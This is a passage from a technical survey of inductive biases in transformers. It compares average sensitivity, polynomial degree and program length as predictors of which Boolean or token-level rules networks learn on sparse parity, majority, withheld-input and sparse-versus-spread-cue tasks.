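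The last row of the table probably accounts for most of the disagreement. The best of many tuned runs shows whether a transformer can learn the function, while the share of successful runs shows how reliably it does so. Barak and colleagues also found that success varied between runs. They counted a configuration as successful if at least 5 of 25 runs solved the task at some learning rate, and by that standard their transformers learned parities of up to four bits out of 30. Small transformers can therefore learn PARITY(20,4), but many runs fail.

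### Why parity is hard for any network trained by gradients

Sparse parity is hard to learn because identifying only some of the relevant bits does not improve a learner's predictions. On random strings, the parity of one set of bits is uncorrelated with the parity of any other set. A learner that has three of the four relevant bits right and the last one wrong predicts correctly exactly half of the time, the same as if all four were wrong.

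Learning theorists make this precise with the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, an algorithm can query only averages of bounded quantities over the data, not individual examples, and each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent works in much the same way, since a gradient is an average over examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the main result informally: a statistical-query algorithm that can learn any parity of d bits needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

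The answer to a query depends on the hidden parity only through the query's Fourier coefficient on the hidden set of bits. Because the query is bounded, its squared coefficients sum to at most 1, so no more than 1/τ² sets can have a coefficient larger than τ. Each query therefore tests at most about 1/τ² of the 2^d possible parities, and its answer gives no usable information about the rest. For the parity of k bits out of n, Barak and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of queries that grows like n^k at a constant noise level, even though about k·log n examples contain enough information to identify the bits.

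The signal for PARITY(40,4) is weak. There are 91,390 ways to choose four bits out of 40. If the squared correlations of a bounded quantity with all the corresponding parities sum to at most 1, the typical correlation is at most 1/302, or about 0.003. An average over a batch of 500 strings has a random error of up to about 0.045, more than ten times as large.

The difficulty comes from using averages, and an algorithm that works with individual examples can avoid it. Each correctly labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns record which bits are relevant, and Gaussian elimination solves these equations quickly. This method fails when some labels are wrong. For parity with noisy labels, *From Approximation to Emergence* cites an algorithm that takes subexponential time, which is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial.

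These results apply to gradient training in general, so a transformer's trouble with long sparse parities is not evidence of a bias specific to transformers. At length 40, the LSTMs did worse than the transformers.

The statistical-query bound concerns a search among many possible parities, but there is only one parity over all n bits, and an algorithm could output it without looking at any data. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the statistical-query framework therefore cannot explain why a single fixed parity is hard to learn. Any such explanation has to depend on the particular network and training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent can learn any parity if the network is contrived enough to make training carry out Gaussian elimination. In practice, though, full parity is no easier for gradient methods to learn than parities of fewer bits.

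The contrast between transformers and LSTMs on full parity is therefore a real difference between the architectures, but it may be due more to the LSTM's step-by-step design, which suits parity unusually well, than to anything about transformers. Feedforward networks also have trouble with full parity, so the transformer's trouble with it isn't enough to show that attention is responsible.

### Majority against sparse parity

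Majority is a good test of whether average sensitivity predicts difficulty, because it has a higher average sensitivity than some parities that are hard for transformers to learn. Calculated from the definitions, the average sensitivity at n = 40 is about 5.0 for majority and 4 for PARITY(40,4). If average sensitivity predicts difficulty, the sparse parity should be slightly easier to learn.

The experiments suggest the opposite. The closest comparison is at length 100, where majority has an average sensitivity of about 8.0 and PARITY(100,5) has 5. Every transformer that Kövér and colleagues trained on majority learned it perfectly, whereas Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get transformers to generalise with five relevant bits out of 100. The two groups used different training procedures, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Peters and colleagues also call sparse parity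 "significantly harder to learn" than sparse majority. Their transformers reliably learned the majority of five bits out of 40 from 2,000 clean strings, while many runs on PARITY(20,4) failed with 5,000. However, that result doesn't count against a preference for low sensitivity, because the majority of five bits has an average sensitivity of only 1.875.

Majority is easier to learn than parity because each bit alone is correlated with the label. At length 40, that correlation is about 0.125, nearly three times the random error in a batch of 500 strings, so a network can begin to learn majority from the first few batches. In a four-bit parity, no group of fewer than four bits is correlated with the label.

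Degree ranks the pair even less accurately than sensitivity does. PARITY(40,4) has degree 4, while majority on 40 bits has degree 40 because its expansion includes the product of all 40 bits, with a small coefficient. By degree, majority should be as hard as full parity, even though about 63% of its total squared weight is on single bits.

A better guide is the size of the smallest group of bits whose parity correlates with the label. The table below lists the targets in order of average sensitivity. Its three measures are calculated arithmetically.

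| Target | Average sensitivity | Degree | Smallest correlated group | Outcome for transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first bit, n = 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | every model learned it |
| Majority of 5 bits out of 40 | 1.875 | 5 | 1 | learned reliably |
| PARITY(40,4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | learned after a plateau |
| PARITY(100,5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | did not generalise |
| Majority, n = 100 | 8.0 | 100 | 1 | every model learned it |
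| Parity, n = 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | not learned |

The three measures are equal for any parity, so experiments on parities alone cannot distinguish them. They differ for majority on 100 bits, and only the smallest correlated group places it among the easy functions. Minimum sensitivity also orders majority and sparse parity correctly, since it is 0 for majority and 4 for PARITY(40,4).

The same measure helps explain the results on random sparse functions. In a random function of five bits, a given bit has zero correlation with the label only about one time in seven, so almost every such function has at least one relevant bit that a network can detect without the other bits.

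However, the smallest correlated group indicates only where learning can start, not whether training will learn the whole function. In Mixed Parity, the expansion has four terms with coefficients of equal magnitude, which contain 4, 5, 29 and 30 bits if the selecting bit is not one of the four chosen ones. The transformers' results match what a network would get if it had learned only the two short terms.

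### When two rules produce the same labels

Transformers can learn both PARITY(40,4) and a sparse majority, so difficulty does not rule out either one if both fit the training data. The majority usually takes fewer steps, so a network might fit the data with it before the plateau for parity ends. This prediction assumes that each rule is as hard to learn from the shared data as it was when it was the only target.

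That assumption often fails, because the difficulty of a rule depends on which inputs the training data contain. The results above are for uniformly random strings, but Barak and colleagues cite several papers in which neural networks learn parities efficiently from other input distributions. Two rules can agree on every training example only if the data leave out the inputs on which they differ, and removing those inputs changes the correlations.

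The two-bit example from the start shows this on a small scale. Over all four inputs, the product of the two bits has zero correlation with the first bit. Withholding (−1, −1) raises the correlation to 1/3 over the remaining three inputs. AND has the same correlation there because it gives the same labels as the product. Every gradient computed from this training set is therefore the same under either rule, and the difficulty of learning parity from random strings does not determine which answer the network will give on the fourth input.

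## Two rules that agree on every training example

In the two-bit example, the product and AND fit the same training data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on strings of 15 to 40 bits in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. Their transformers learned something close to the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data, even when that polynomial was more sensitive than the function that produced the labels. But in two other papers' experiments, one with AND and one with three-valued inputs, transformers learned higher-degree rules, and sensitivity predicts those results better than degree does.

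### Withholding part of the input space

In the simplest task, the target is x₀x₁, the product of the first two bits of a 15-bit string. Abbe and colleagues withheld every string that begins with (−1, −1) and trained on the other 24,576. A network that fits this training set can make errors only on the withheld strings.

Every training string has at least one +1 among its first two bits, so (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) = 0. Multiplying this out gives

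x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1.

The right-hand side is the linear rule from the two-bit example. It gives −3 on the withheld strings, where the target is +1. The networks output real numbers and train on squared error, so they can output −3.

Every rule that fits and depends only on these two bits is a mixture of the two:

(1 − α)(x₀ + x₁ − 1) + αx₀x₁.

Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage. It is 0 for the linear rule and 1 for the target, and the output on the withheld strings is 4α − 3. At α = ½ the output is −1, so the rule is AND. To measure α, they ran the trained network on all the strings, seen and withheld, and averaged the product of its output and x₀x₁. This average is the network's Fourier coefficient on x₀x₁, which equals α.

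One hypothesis is that networks learn the minimum-degree interpolator, the function of lowest degree that agrees with the target on the whole seen domain. Ties go to the function with the least squared weight on terms of the highest degree, then on terms of the next degree down, and so on. This always leaves exactly one function. For example, if x₀ is always +1 in training, then x₀x₁ + x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₂x₃ both have degree 2, but x₁ + x₂x₃ is the minimum-degree interpolator because it has less weight on degree-2 terms.

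Four of their tasks were as follows.

| Target | Withheld strings | Minimum-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| Product: x₀x₁ | x₀ = x₁ = −1 | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
| Three pairs: x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₀x₂ | x₀x₁x₂ = −1 | x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁ |
| Cyclic: x₀x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁₄x₀x₁ | x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₀x₁x₂ becomes 1 − (x₀ + x₁ + x₂) + (x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₀x₂), and the other 14 terms stay |
| Majority of x₀, x₁, x₂ | x₀ = x₁ = −1 | ½(x₀ + x₁ + 2x₂ − x₀x₂ − x₁x₂) |

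In the three-pairs task, x₀x₁x₂ is +1 in every training string, so the product of any two of these bits equals the third. The majority task used 40-bit strings. There are too many of these strings to list, so the networks trained on 32,768 random ones from the seen domain.

### What the transformers learned

The transformers had 12 layers, and every position could attend to every other. Abbe and colleagues trained ten on each task and averaged the coefficients. On the three 15-bit tasks, the coefficients of the replaceable high-degree terms ended close to zero, and the lower-degree terms took their place. The paper plots these coefficients without listing their values, but it reports an error of 8.14 ± 0.9 on the cyclic task. The exact minimum-degree interpolator is off by 8 on one string in eight, so its mean squared error over all strings is 64/8 = 8, close to the reported error.

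The transformers preferred the lower-degree rule even when the target was more symmetric. Rotating the bits of a string leaves the cyclic target unchanged, and swapping any two of the three voters leaves majority unchanged, but neither minimum-degree interpolator has the same symmetry. The transformer could still learn the cyclic target. When Abbe and colleagues penalized it for changing its output after the bits were shuffled, the error fell to 0.95 and the network recovered most of the x₀x₁x₂ term.

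The transformers' bias was imperfect, with slight leakage on majority and some leakage on x₀x₁ that remained when the strings grew from 15 bits to 40. The bias is also not specific to transformers, since a feedforward network with four hidden layers and a very wide network with one hidden layer both favoured the low-degree terms, though with more leakage. In the feedforward network, higher learning rates increased the leakage on x₀x₁, but it always stayed below ½.

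### Why training might favour low degree

Abbe and colleagues prove that some simpler models learn the minimum-degree interpolator. Their most general theorem covers random features models, which are networks with one hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. If the output weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the smallest ones that fit the data.

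Small weights lead to low degree because a random hidden unit correlates only weakly with products of many bits. On strings of length d, its squared coefficient on a product of k bits is about 1/dᵏ on average, so a product of more bits requires larger output weights. Ignoring constants, training chooses the fitting function g with the smallest value of

Σ_S d^|S| · ĝ(S)².

Average sensitivity is Σ_S |S| · ĝ(S)². In this sum, the penalty on a term grows in proportion to its number of bits, while the random-features penalty is multiplied by d with every extra bit. With d = 15, the random-features penalty is 225 for x₀x₁ and 31 for x₀ + x₁ − 1, while both have average sensitivity 2. As d grows, even a little weight on a higher degree adds more to the random-features penalty than any fixed amount on lower degrees, which is the ordering that defines the minimum-degree interpolator.

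The theorem assumes that the target depends on a bounded number of bits, and it restricts the activation function (the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies). The popular ReLU function doesn't meet this restriction. In one experiment, a random features model with ReLU gave equal weight to x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ when x₀ was always +1 in training.

Two further theorems cover linear networks trained from small initial weights on a linear target with one bit held constant. In that case, the minimum-degree interpolator replaces the bit with its fixed value. None of the theorems covers transformers, so the evidence about transformers is experimental.

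### Where degree and sensitivity disagree

One can calculate the average sensitivity of both rules in each task from the definitions. Sensitivity has two versions here because the outputs are real numbers. Real-valued sensitivity, which Hahn and Rofin use, sums the squared changes in output from flipping each input bit and divides by 4. Thresholded sensitivity replaces each output with its sign, then counts the input bits whose flip changes the sign.

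| Task | Real-valued: target | Real-valued: minimum-degree | Thresholded: target | Thresholded: minimum-degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Three pairs | 9.625 | 4.8125 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cyclic, replaced term only | 3 | 9 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Majority | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The cyclic task shows that the two versions can give opposite rankings. The term x₀x₁x₂ has a real-valued sensitivity of 3. Its replacement has three single bits, which contribute 1 each, and three pairs, which contribute 2 each, for a total of 9. For the whole function, the replacement raises the sensitivity from 45 to 51. Much of the increase comes from the withheld pattern (−1, −1, −1), where the replacement equals 7, while it equals 1 at the three neighbouring patterns. Thresholding turns the 7 into +1, so flipping a bit between that pattern and a neighbour no longer changes the output. Only 9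 of the 12 pairs of neighbouring patterns then differ, which reduces the replacement's sensitivity to 2.25, below the original term's 3.

The real-valued version suits these experiments because the networks were trained on squared error and could output any number. It predicts the target in the cyclic and majority tasks but does not distinguish between the rules in the product task. The transformers came close to the minimum-degree interpolator every time, so degree is the better predictor here.

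A stricter test compares the transformer's rule with the least sensitive of all the rules that fit. When the data leave out a single pattern of the relevant bits, real-valued sensitivity is lowest if the output there is the average of its neighbours' outputs. For x₀x₁, both neighbours of (−1, −1) have output −1, so minimising sensitivity also gives −1. This matches AND and has a leakage of ½. In the three-pairs task, minimising sensitivity leaves a third of the weight on the pairs. The corresponding coefficients in Abbe and colleagues' transformers were near zero in both tasks. For the cyclic task, a similar calculation gives the least sensitive rule an error of about 1.6, well below the 8.14 they measured.

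If Abbe and colleagues had recorded only the sign of each output, their results would have looked like evidence of a preference for low-sensitivity rules. In the product and majority tasks, the thresholded minimum-degree interpolator is the least sensitive Boolean function that fits the signs of the training labels, and so is the replaced term in the cyclic task. In the three-pairs task, however, another Boolean function fits the signs with a lower sensitivity of 0.75.

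Accuracy alone may not show which rule a transformer learned. In *Making Transformers Logical*, a study of how attention masks change these outcomes, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) found that standard transformers labelled none of the withheld strings correctly in the product task. They would score the same whether they had learned AND, which outputs −1 on those strings, or the minimum-degree interpolator, which outputs −3. If the reported loss of 1.41 is squared error averaged over all strings, the typical output was about −1.4, which is closer to AND.

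The disagreement between the two measures is even greater for parity when the training strings contain only a few −1s. Abbe and colleagues prove that if no training string has more than r of them, some rule of degree at most r matches parity on all the training strings. For four bits and r = 2 the rule is

3 − 2(x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + (the sum of all six pairs).

Its real-valued sensitivity is 28, compared with 4 for parity, but falls to 2 after thresholding. Abbe and colleagues use this result to explain why networks trained on short parity problems fail on longer ones, where length is the number of −1s. In their tests with feedforward networks on 15 bits, the fewer −1s they allowed in training, the less weight the networks put on the full parity and the more they put on low-degree terms.

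### When the preference for low degree weakens

The preference depends partly on how many irrelevant bits the strings contain. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of four bits with x₀ always +1. When the strings had no other bits, and so only eight training strings existed, the transformers almost recovered the full four-bit parity. With a few irrelevant bits added, the weight on x₀x₁x₂x₃ fell rapidly and they learned x₁x₂x₃ instead. The degree and sensitivity of x₁x₂x₃ are both 3, while those of x₀x₁x₂x₃ are both 4, so a preference for low degree or low sensitivity doesn't explain the result on the shortest strings. On the two-bit product, the transformers strongly preferred the lower-degree rule even when the strings were short.

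The direction of attention also matters. Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues trained causally masked transformers on the product of two bits out of 16, holding one of the two at +1. A transformer can then fit the training data with a rule that copies the other bit. This rule has a sensitivity of 1, while the product has a sensitivity of 2.

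With position vectors, the transformers nearly always copied. The average leakage was 0.17 in one arrangement of the bits and at most 0.02 in the other seven. Without position vectors, the average leakage rose to 0.55 when the target was x₀x₁ with x₀ constant, and to 0.47 when the target was x₁₄x₁₅ with x₁₅ constant. In the other six arrangements it was 0.15 or less.

A network with leakage α near ½ is not close to either rule. When the constant bit changes to −1, the network's output is (1 − 2α) times the other bit, so the multiplier is −0.10 at a leakage of 0.55 and +0.06 at 0.47. These two networks would put the strings in different classes, although both outputs are close to zero. The results also depend on where the relevant bits are in the string, which does not affect degree or average sensitivity.

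### AND when some bits never vary

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) designed a counterexample to an earlier version of Abbe and colleagues' hypothesis. The target is AND over 20 bits. Half of the training examples are the string of all 1s, and the other half have a single 0 in the first 15 positions. The last five bits are always 1 in training, so AND over the first 15 bits fits the training data just as well as AND over all 20.

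The test strings have the single 0 among the last five positions instead. A standard transformer with a causal mask classified them all correctly, so it had learned to use bits that never varied in training.

The minimum-degree interpolator cannot do this. If a bit is constant in training, removing it from any term leaves the training outputs unchanged and lowers the degree. With 1 written as +1 and 0 as −1, the interpolator is the sum of the first 15 bits minus 14, which is positive only when all 15 are +1. It would output "true" on every test string and score 50%, because half the test strings are all 1s. Copying the label of the most similar training string would also fail, because a string whose only 0 is at the end is one flip from the all-1s string and two from every other training string.

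Whether sensitivity predicts the transformer's choice depends on which strings one averages over. The figures below follow from the definitions.

| Strings in the average | AND over all 20 bits | AND over the first 15 |
|---|---|---|
| All strings equally | 0.000038 | 0.00092 |
| Training distribution | 10.5 | 8 |
| Test distribution | 10.5 | 15 |

Under the standard definition, which averages sensitivity over all strings, AND over 20 bits is 24 times less sensitive than the other rule. It is also the least sensitive of all the Boolean functions that fit the training examples, so a preference for low sensitivity would select AND here, while a preference for low degree would not.

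The ratio makes the success look more impressive than it is, because both figures are nearly zero and the difference between them is tiny. Of the more than one million 20-bit strings, AND over all 20 bits returns "true" on one, and AND over 15 bits returns "true" on 32.

The ranking is reversed on the training strings. At the all-1s string, which makes up half of the training distribution, 20 single-bit flips change the output of AND over 20 bits, and 15 change the output of AND over 15 bits. At a string with one 0 in the first 15 positions, each rule has one such flip. If training favoured low sensitivity on the strings it uses, the transformer should have ignored the last five bits.

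Zhou and colleagues explain the result by hypothesizing that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. RASP-L is a simplified version of RASP, a programming language designed so that each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A RASP-L program can transform each symbol separately or combine information across positions as attention does, but it has no loops and can do very little arithmetic on positions.

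A program can compute AND over all the bits in one line, by searching the string for a 0 at any position. Ignoring the last five positions would take extra instructions without improving the fit. Zhou and colleagues add that the result does not hold for feedforward networks, which have no attention. This supports a measure of simplicity that depends on the architecture. Degree and sensitivity depend only on the function, so neither can explain why two architectures learn different rules.

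The broader evidence for program length comes from training transformers on short strings and testing them on longer ones. They succeeded on four tasks with short RASP-L programs: counting, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols. They failed on addition, parity, and copying strings with repeats, for which Zhou and colleagues found no short program. A preference for low sensitivity would also predict the failure on parity. But program length is hard to use as a general predictor because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, finding the shortest program is probably intractable. In practice, a prediction relies on the shortest program that someone has written.

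Abbe and colleagues reply that the AND result is a "boundary case" because every bit is relevant to the target. They point to their four-bit parity experiment, in which adding a few irrelevant bits restored the preference for low degree. This explanation is plausible, but they tested parity, not AND. Irrelevant bits would also lengthen the program for AND, since the transformer could no longer search the whole string for a 0. Program length might therefore predict the same change.

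Another possibility is that transformers prefer low degree when degree is measured in building blocks other than products of single bits. In *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a simplified form of attention whose weights depend only on position. They prove that training leads to minimum-degree interpolators, with degree measured in building blocks that depend on how the model encodes position. A rule that is complicated as a polynomial in the bits may be simple in a model's building blocks. This could reconcile the AND result with a preference for low degree, although the theorems cover a much simpler model than the transformer that Zhou and colleagues trained.

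### Inputs with more than two values

The preference for low degree also seems to depend on how the inputs are encoded. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) repeats the product task with inputs that can be −1, 0 or 1. The target is x₁x₂, and in every training example at least one input is 1. As before, x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits all the training data, and no rule of lower degree does.

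The transformer learned a different rule. Its coefficients settled close to those of

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. Checking all nine combinations of values shows that this polynomial is simply the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The three rules agree on the training data but give different answers on the withheld inputs.

| Withheld (x₁, x₂) | Target x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Smaller of the two |
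|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) or (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The transformer learned the least sensitive of these three rules. Flipping a bit has no direct equivalent when an input has three values, but one can redraw one input at random with the others fixed, take the variance of the output, average it over the values of the other inputs, and sum these averages over all inputs. For bits of ±1, this equals real-valued sensitivity. By this measure, the smaller-of-two rule scores 0.59, the target 0.89 and the linear rule 1.33. On (−1, −1), the transformer's rule gives −1, as AND does, while Abbe and colleagues' transformers gave close to −3 on the Boolean version.

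In another of Pushkin and colleagues' experiments, the target was always 1, each input could be any whole number from −2 to 2, and x₁ was always 1 in training. The transformer learned the constant 1 and ignored x₁. That result doesn't help distinguish the two measures, because a constant has both the lowest degree and the lowest sensitivity.

Random features models can also fail to learn the minimum-degree solution when inputs take more than two values. Pushkin and colleagues prove that one such model, trained on a constant target of 1, converges to ⅖x₁ + ⅗. They also show that the preference for low degree returns if each value is encoded as one of several equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. The values +1 and −1 are the two-point case of this encoding, so the Boolean results may depend partly on a special property of ±1 inputs.

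However, the two transformer experiments on the product differ in learning rate and stopping point as well as in the number of input values. Abbe and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on this task and stopped once the training loss was low enough. Pushkin and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ and continued until the coefficients had settled. When they tried 10⁻⁵, the coefficients had still not settled after six million steps, although the weight on x₁x₂ already looked too large for the linear rule. They leave open whether a low learning rate or early stopping strengthens the preference for low degree. If it does, transformers trained longer on Boolean inputs might also move away from the minimum-degree interpolator.

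## A sparse cue against a cue spread over many tokens

A preference for low sensitivity is easy to confuse with a preference for rules that depend on few inputs. In Boolean functions the two properties often occur together, as they do in the rule that copies one bit, and Bhattamishra and colleagues describe low-sensitivity functions as ones whose value a few bits can determine. To separate the two preferences, *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a task built from tokens instead of bits, and in some versions the rule that depends on fewer tokens is the more sensitive one.

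### Two cues that always agree in training

Each example is a string of 50 tokens with one of two labels. The vocabulary contains one "sparse" token for each label, a set of m "frequent" tokens for each label, and some irrelevant tokens. To make a string, Vasudeva and colleagues pick a label at random and combine:

- one or three copies of that label's sparse token
- between 3 and 32 frequent tokens, with more from that label's set than from the other label's set
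- enough irrelevant tokens to fill the string.

They compare the sparse cue to a film review that keeps repeating one damning word, and the spread-out cue to a review that mixes complaints with a larger amount of praise.

Two rules fit every training string. The sparse rule is based on which sparse token is present, and the spread rule is based on which label has more of the frequent tokens. Vasudeva and colleagues find out which rule a network has learned by testing it on strings whose sparse tokens come from the wrong label. A network that uses the sparse rule scores 0% on these strings, and one that uses the spread rule scores 100%.

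To compare the rules, they extend sensitivity to tokens:

S = (1/T) · Σₜ Pr[the predicted class changes when x replaces token t].

Here T is the length of the string, x is a random replacement token, and the probability also averages over the training strings. In this task, x is equally likely to be any token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only two symbols and all strings were equally likely, S would be half the normalised sensitivity, because a random bit matches the bit it replaces half the time.

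S depends mostly on the lead, which is how many more tokens a string has for the correct label than for the other. One replacement can remove a token for the correct label and add one for the other, which reduces the lead by two. With three sparse tokens, no single replacement can change the sparse rule's answer, so the rule has zero sensitivity. With only one, a replacement can delete the cue or produce a tie by adding the opposite sparse token. Similarly, if a string has 17 frequent tokens, 12 for the correct label and 5 for the other, the lead is 7 and no single replacement can change the spread rule's answer.

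The six settings and their results are as follows. The leads follow from the recipe for making strings.

| Sparse tokens per string | Lead of the spread cue | Frequent tokens in each label's set (m) | Sensitivity of sparse rule | Sensitivity of spread rule | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.1315 | sparse |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 0.2878 | sparse |
| 3 | 1 | 28 | 0 | 0.4502 | sparse |
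| 1 | 7 | 10 | 0.0339 | 0 | spread |
| 1 | 7 | 20 | 0.0339 | 0 | spread |
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 0.0339 | 0 | spread |

The network was a single attention layer with one head and a linear output, trained on 1,000 strings. It learned the less sensitive rule every time. Its attention weights were highest on the sparse tokens when it learned the sparse rule, and on the frequent tokens when it learned the spread rule. A preference for few inputs cannot explain the last three rows, where the network relied on sets of 20 to 72 different tokens although two would have been enough.

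### Lead and learning speed

The experiment separates sensitivity from sparsity, but not from the size of the lead. In every setting, the network learned the cue whose lead was larger, either by 3 to 1 or by at least 6 to 1. A network that followed whichever cue had more tokens in its favour would have given the same results.

Learning speed is another possible explanation. Suppose that attention is spread evenly over the string at the start of training, as it nearly is when the initial weights are small. The output is then a weighted sum of token counts. After one gradient step from zero, the weight on each sparse token is proportional to the number of sparse tokens, s. The weight on each frequent token is proportional to L/m, where L is the lead, because the m tokens share the lead between them. Multiplying these weights by the counts in a typical string gives the contribution of each cue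 to the output:

sparse cue: s²  spread cue: L²/m.

In the first three settings, the sparse cue contributes 9 and the spread cue at most 0.17. In the next two, the sparse cue contributes 1 and the spread cue 4.9 or 2.45. So in five of the six settings, the faster cue is also the less sensitive one. In the last setting the two cues tie at 1, yet the network learned the spread rule, as the sensitivity explanation predicts. This is only weak evidence against the speed explanation, because the calculation covers a single step and ignores changes in attention.

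Two further settings would distinguish the explanations. With one sparse token, a lead of 3 and m = 20, the spread rule has zero sensitivity but the sparse cue starts ahead, 1 to 0.45, so the sensitivity explanation predicts the spread rule and the speed explanation predicts the sparse rule. The second setting would separate sensitivity from the lead by using one sparse token and 20 frequent tokens, 11 for the correct label and 9 for the other, with m = 28. The spread cue would have the larger lead, 2 to 1, but in a vocabulary of 59 tokens its rule would also be more sensitive, at about 0.10 compared with 0.04.

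The result also depends on which strings the average covers. Vasudeva and colleagues average over training strings, whereas the Boolean definition averages over all inputs. By a rough calculation, on strings of 50 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the spread rule is three to four times as sensitive as the sparse rule in the last three settings, because only two tokens in the vocabulary affect the sparse rule's output. Averaging over all inputs would therefore predict the wrong rule in all three. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with AND, however, the average over all inputs predicted the transformer's choice and the average over training strings did not, so neither version predicts both results.

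Vasudeva and colleagues tested the two cues against each other only on the attention model, so their experiment doesn't show whether an LSTM or a feedforward network would rely on a different cue.

### Adding noise instead of replacing tokens

The replacement distribution affects the size of the measured sensitivity. In the second setting of the table, 0.2878 is high mainly because a random replacement often adds a frequent token for the wrong label. If all replacements were irrelevant tokens, the figure would be 3/50, or 0.06, since only replacing one of the three frequent tokens for the correct label would matter. (Both figures count a tie as a changed prediction.)

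For images and text, Vasudeva and colleagues add Gaussian noise to a token instead of replacing it. An image token is a small square patch, and a text token is the vector that represents a word or part of a word. An earlier version of the paper, *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2024), explains that a random patch can be very different from the original, while the Boolean definition compares neighbouring inputs. The variance of the noise controls how far the new token is from the old one. On images, they add noise to each patch five times and count how often the predicted class changes. They measure sensitivity on training data because they want to know which functions a network prefers to fit, and performance on new data would complicate the comparison.

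In the text experiments, however, the noise is large. Layer normalisation gives each word vector a variance of about 1 before the noise is added, and the noise has a variance of 15, so its standard deviation is nearly four times that of the vector. Adding this much noise is closer to erasing a word than to swapping it for one with a similar vector. A variance of 4 gave similar results, but that noise still has twice the standard deviation of the vector.

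On images, the gap between architectures is smaller when noise is added to the whole input. The table compares two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer, and two text classifiers.

| Networks and data | Noise on one token at a time | Noise on the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 / vision transformer, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.0827 / 0.0050 | 0.0172 / 0.0082 |
| LSTM / RoBERTa, pairs of questions | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.05 |

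On the photographs, the ratio falls from about 17 to about 2. Vasudeva and colleagues take this as a reason to use noise on single tokens, since such noise distinguishes transformers more clearly. But choosing a measure because it shows a larger difference makes the size of that difference weaker evidence.

The difference in sensitivity between transformers and LSTMs can disappear when whole words are replaced, as it did in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiment on film reviews. Vasudeva and colleagues also cite work by Bombari and Mondelli in which untrained attention layers were more sensitive to single words than fully connected layers were. The claim that transformers learn less sensitive functions on text therefore depends on what counts as a small change to a sentence.

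### Transformers and other architectures on images and text

The comparisons cover feedforward networks, convolutional networks (which slide small filters across an image), ConvMixer (which divides an image into patches but has no attention) and LSTMs. The table gives sensitivity at the end of training, measured with noise on one token at a time.

| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
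| CIFAR-10: small photographs, ten classes | 0.0014 and 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.0827, ConvMixer 0.0829, DenseNet-121 0.3673 |
| Fashion-MNIST: pictures of clothing | 0.0098 | convolutional 0.0453, feedforward 0.0505 and 0.0559 |
| SVHN: house numbers | 0.0147 | ResNet-18 0.0516 |
| ImageNet: photographs, 1,000 classes | 0.0191 | ConvNext 0.0342 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
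| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

The transformers are less sensitive in every row, but the gap ranges from a factor of less than 2 on ImageNet to more than 250 between the most and least sensitive models on CIFAR-10. Sensitivity also varies among convolutional networks. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 reached similar training accuracy, yet one is more than four times as sensitive as the other.

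On images, Vasudeva and colleagues compared networks with similar training accuracy, so the differences in sensitivity are not due to some networks fitting the data less well. ConvMixer divides images into patches but has high sensitivity, so patches alone are not enough to produce low sensitivity. Increasing the vision transformer's depth from 4 to 10 layers or its attention heads from 16 to 32 had almost no effect on its sensitivity on CIFAR-10. Training the vision transformer with Adam instead of SGD raised its sensitivity only slightly.

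Model size was controlled less tightly across architectures. On ImageNet, both pre-trained networks had an accuracy of 85%, but the transformer was the "large" model of its family and ConvNext the "tiny" one. Learning rates also differed, and a higher rate may itself favour flatter, less sensitive solutions. On CIFAR-10, the less sensitive of the two convolutional networks used a rate of 0.001, while the more sensitive of the two transformers used 0.1. But learning rate cannot explain the whole gap. ConvMixer used 0.06 and was still about as sensitive as ResNet-18, and on Fashion-MNIST a feedforward network was nearly six times as sensitive as a transformer with the same rate.

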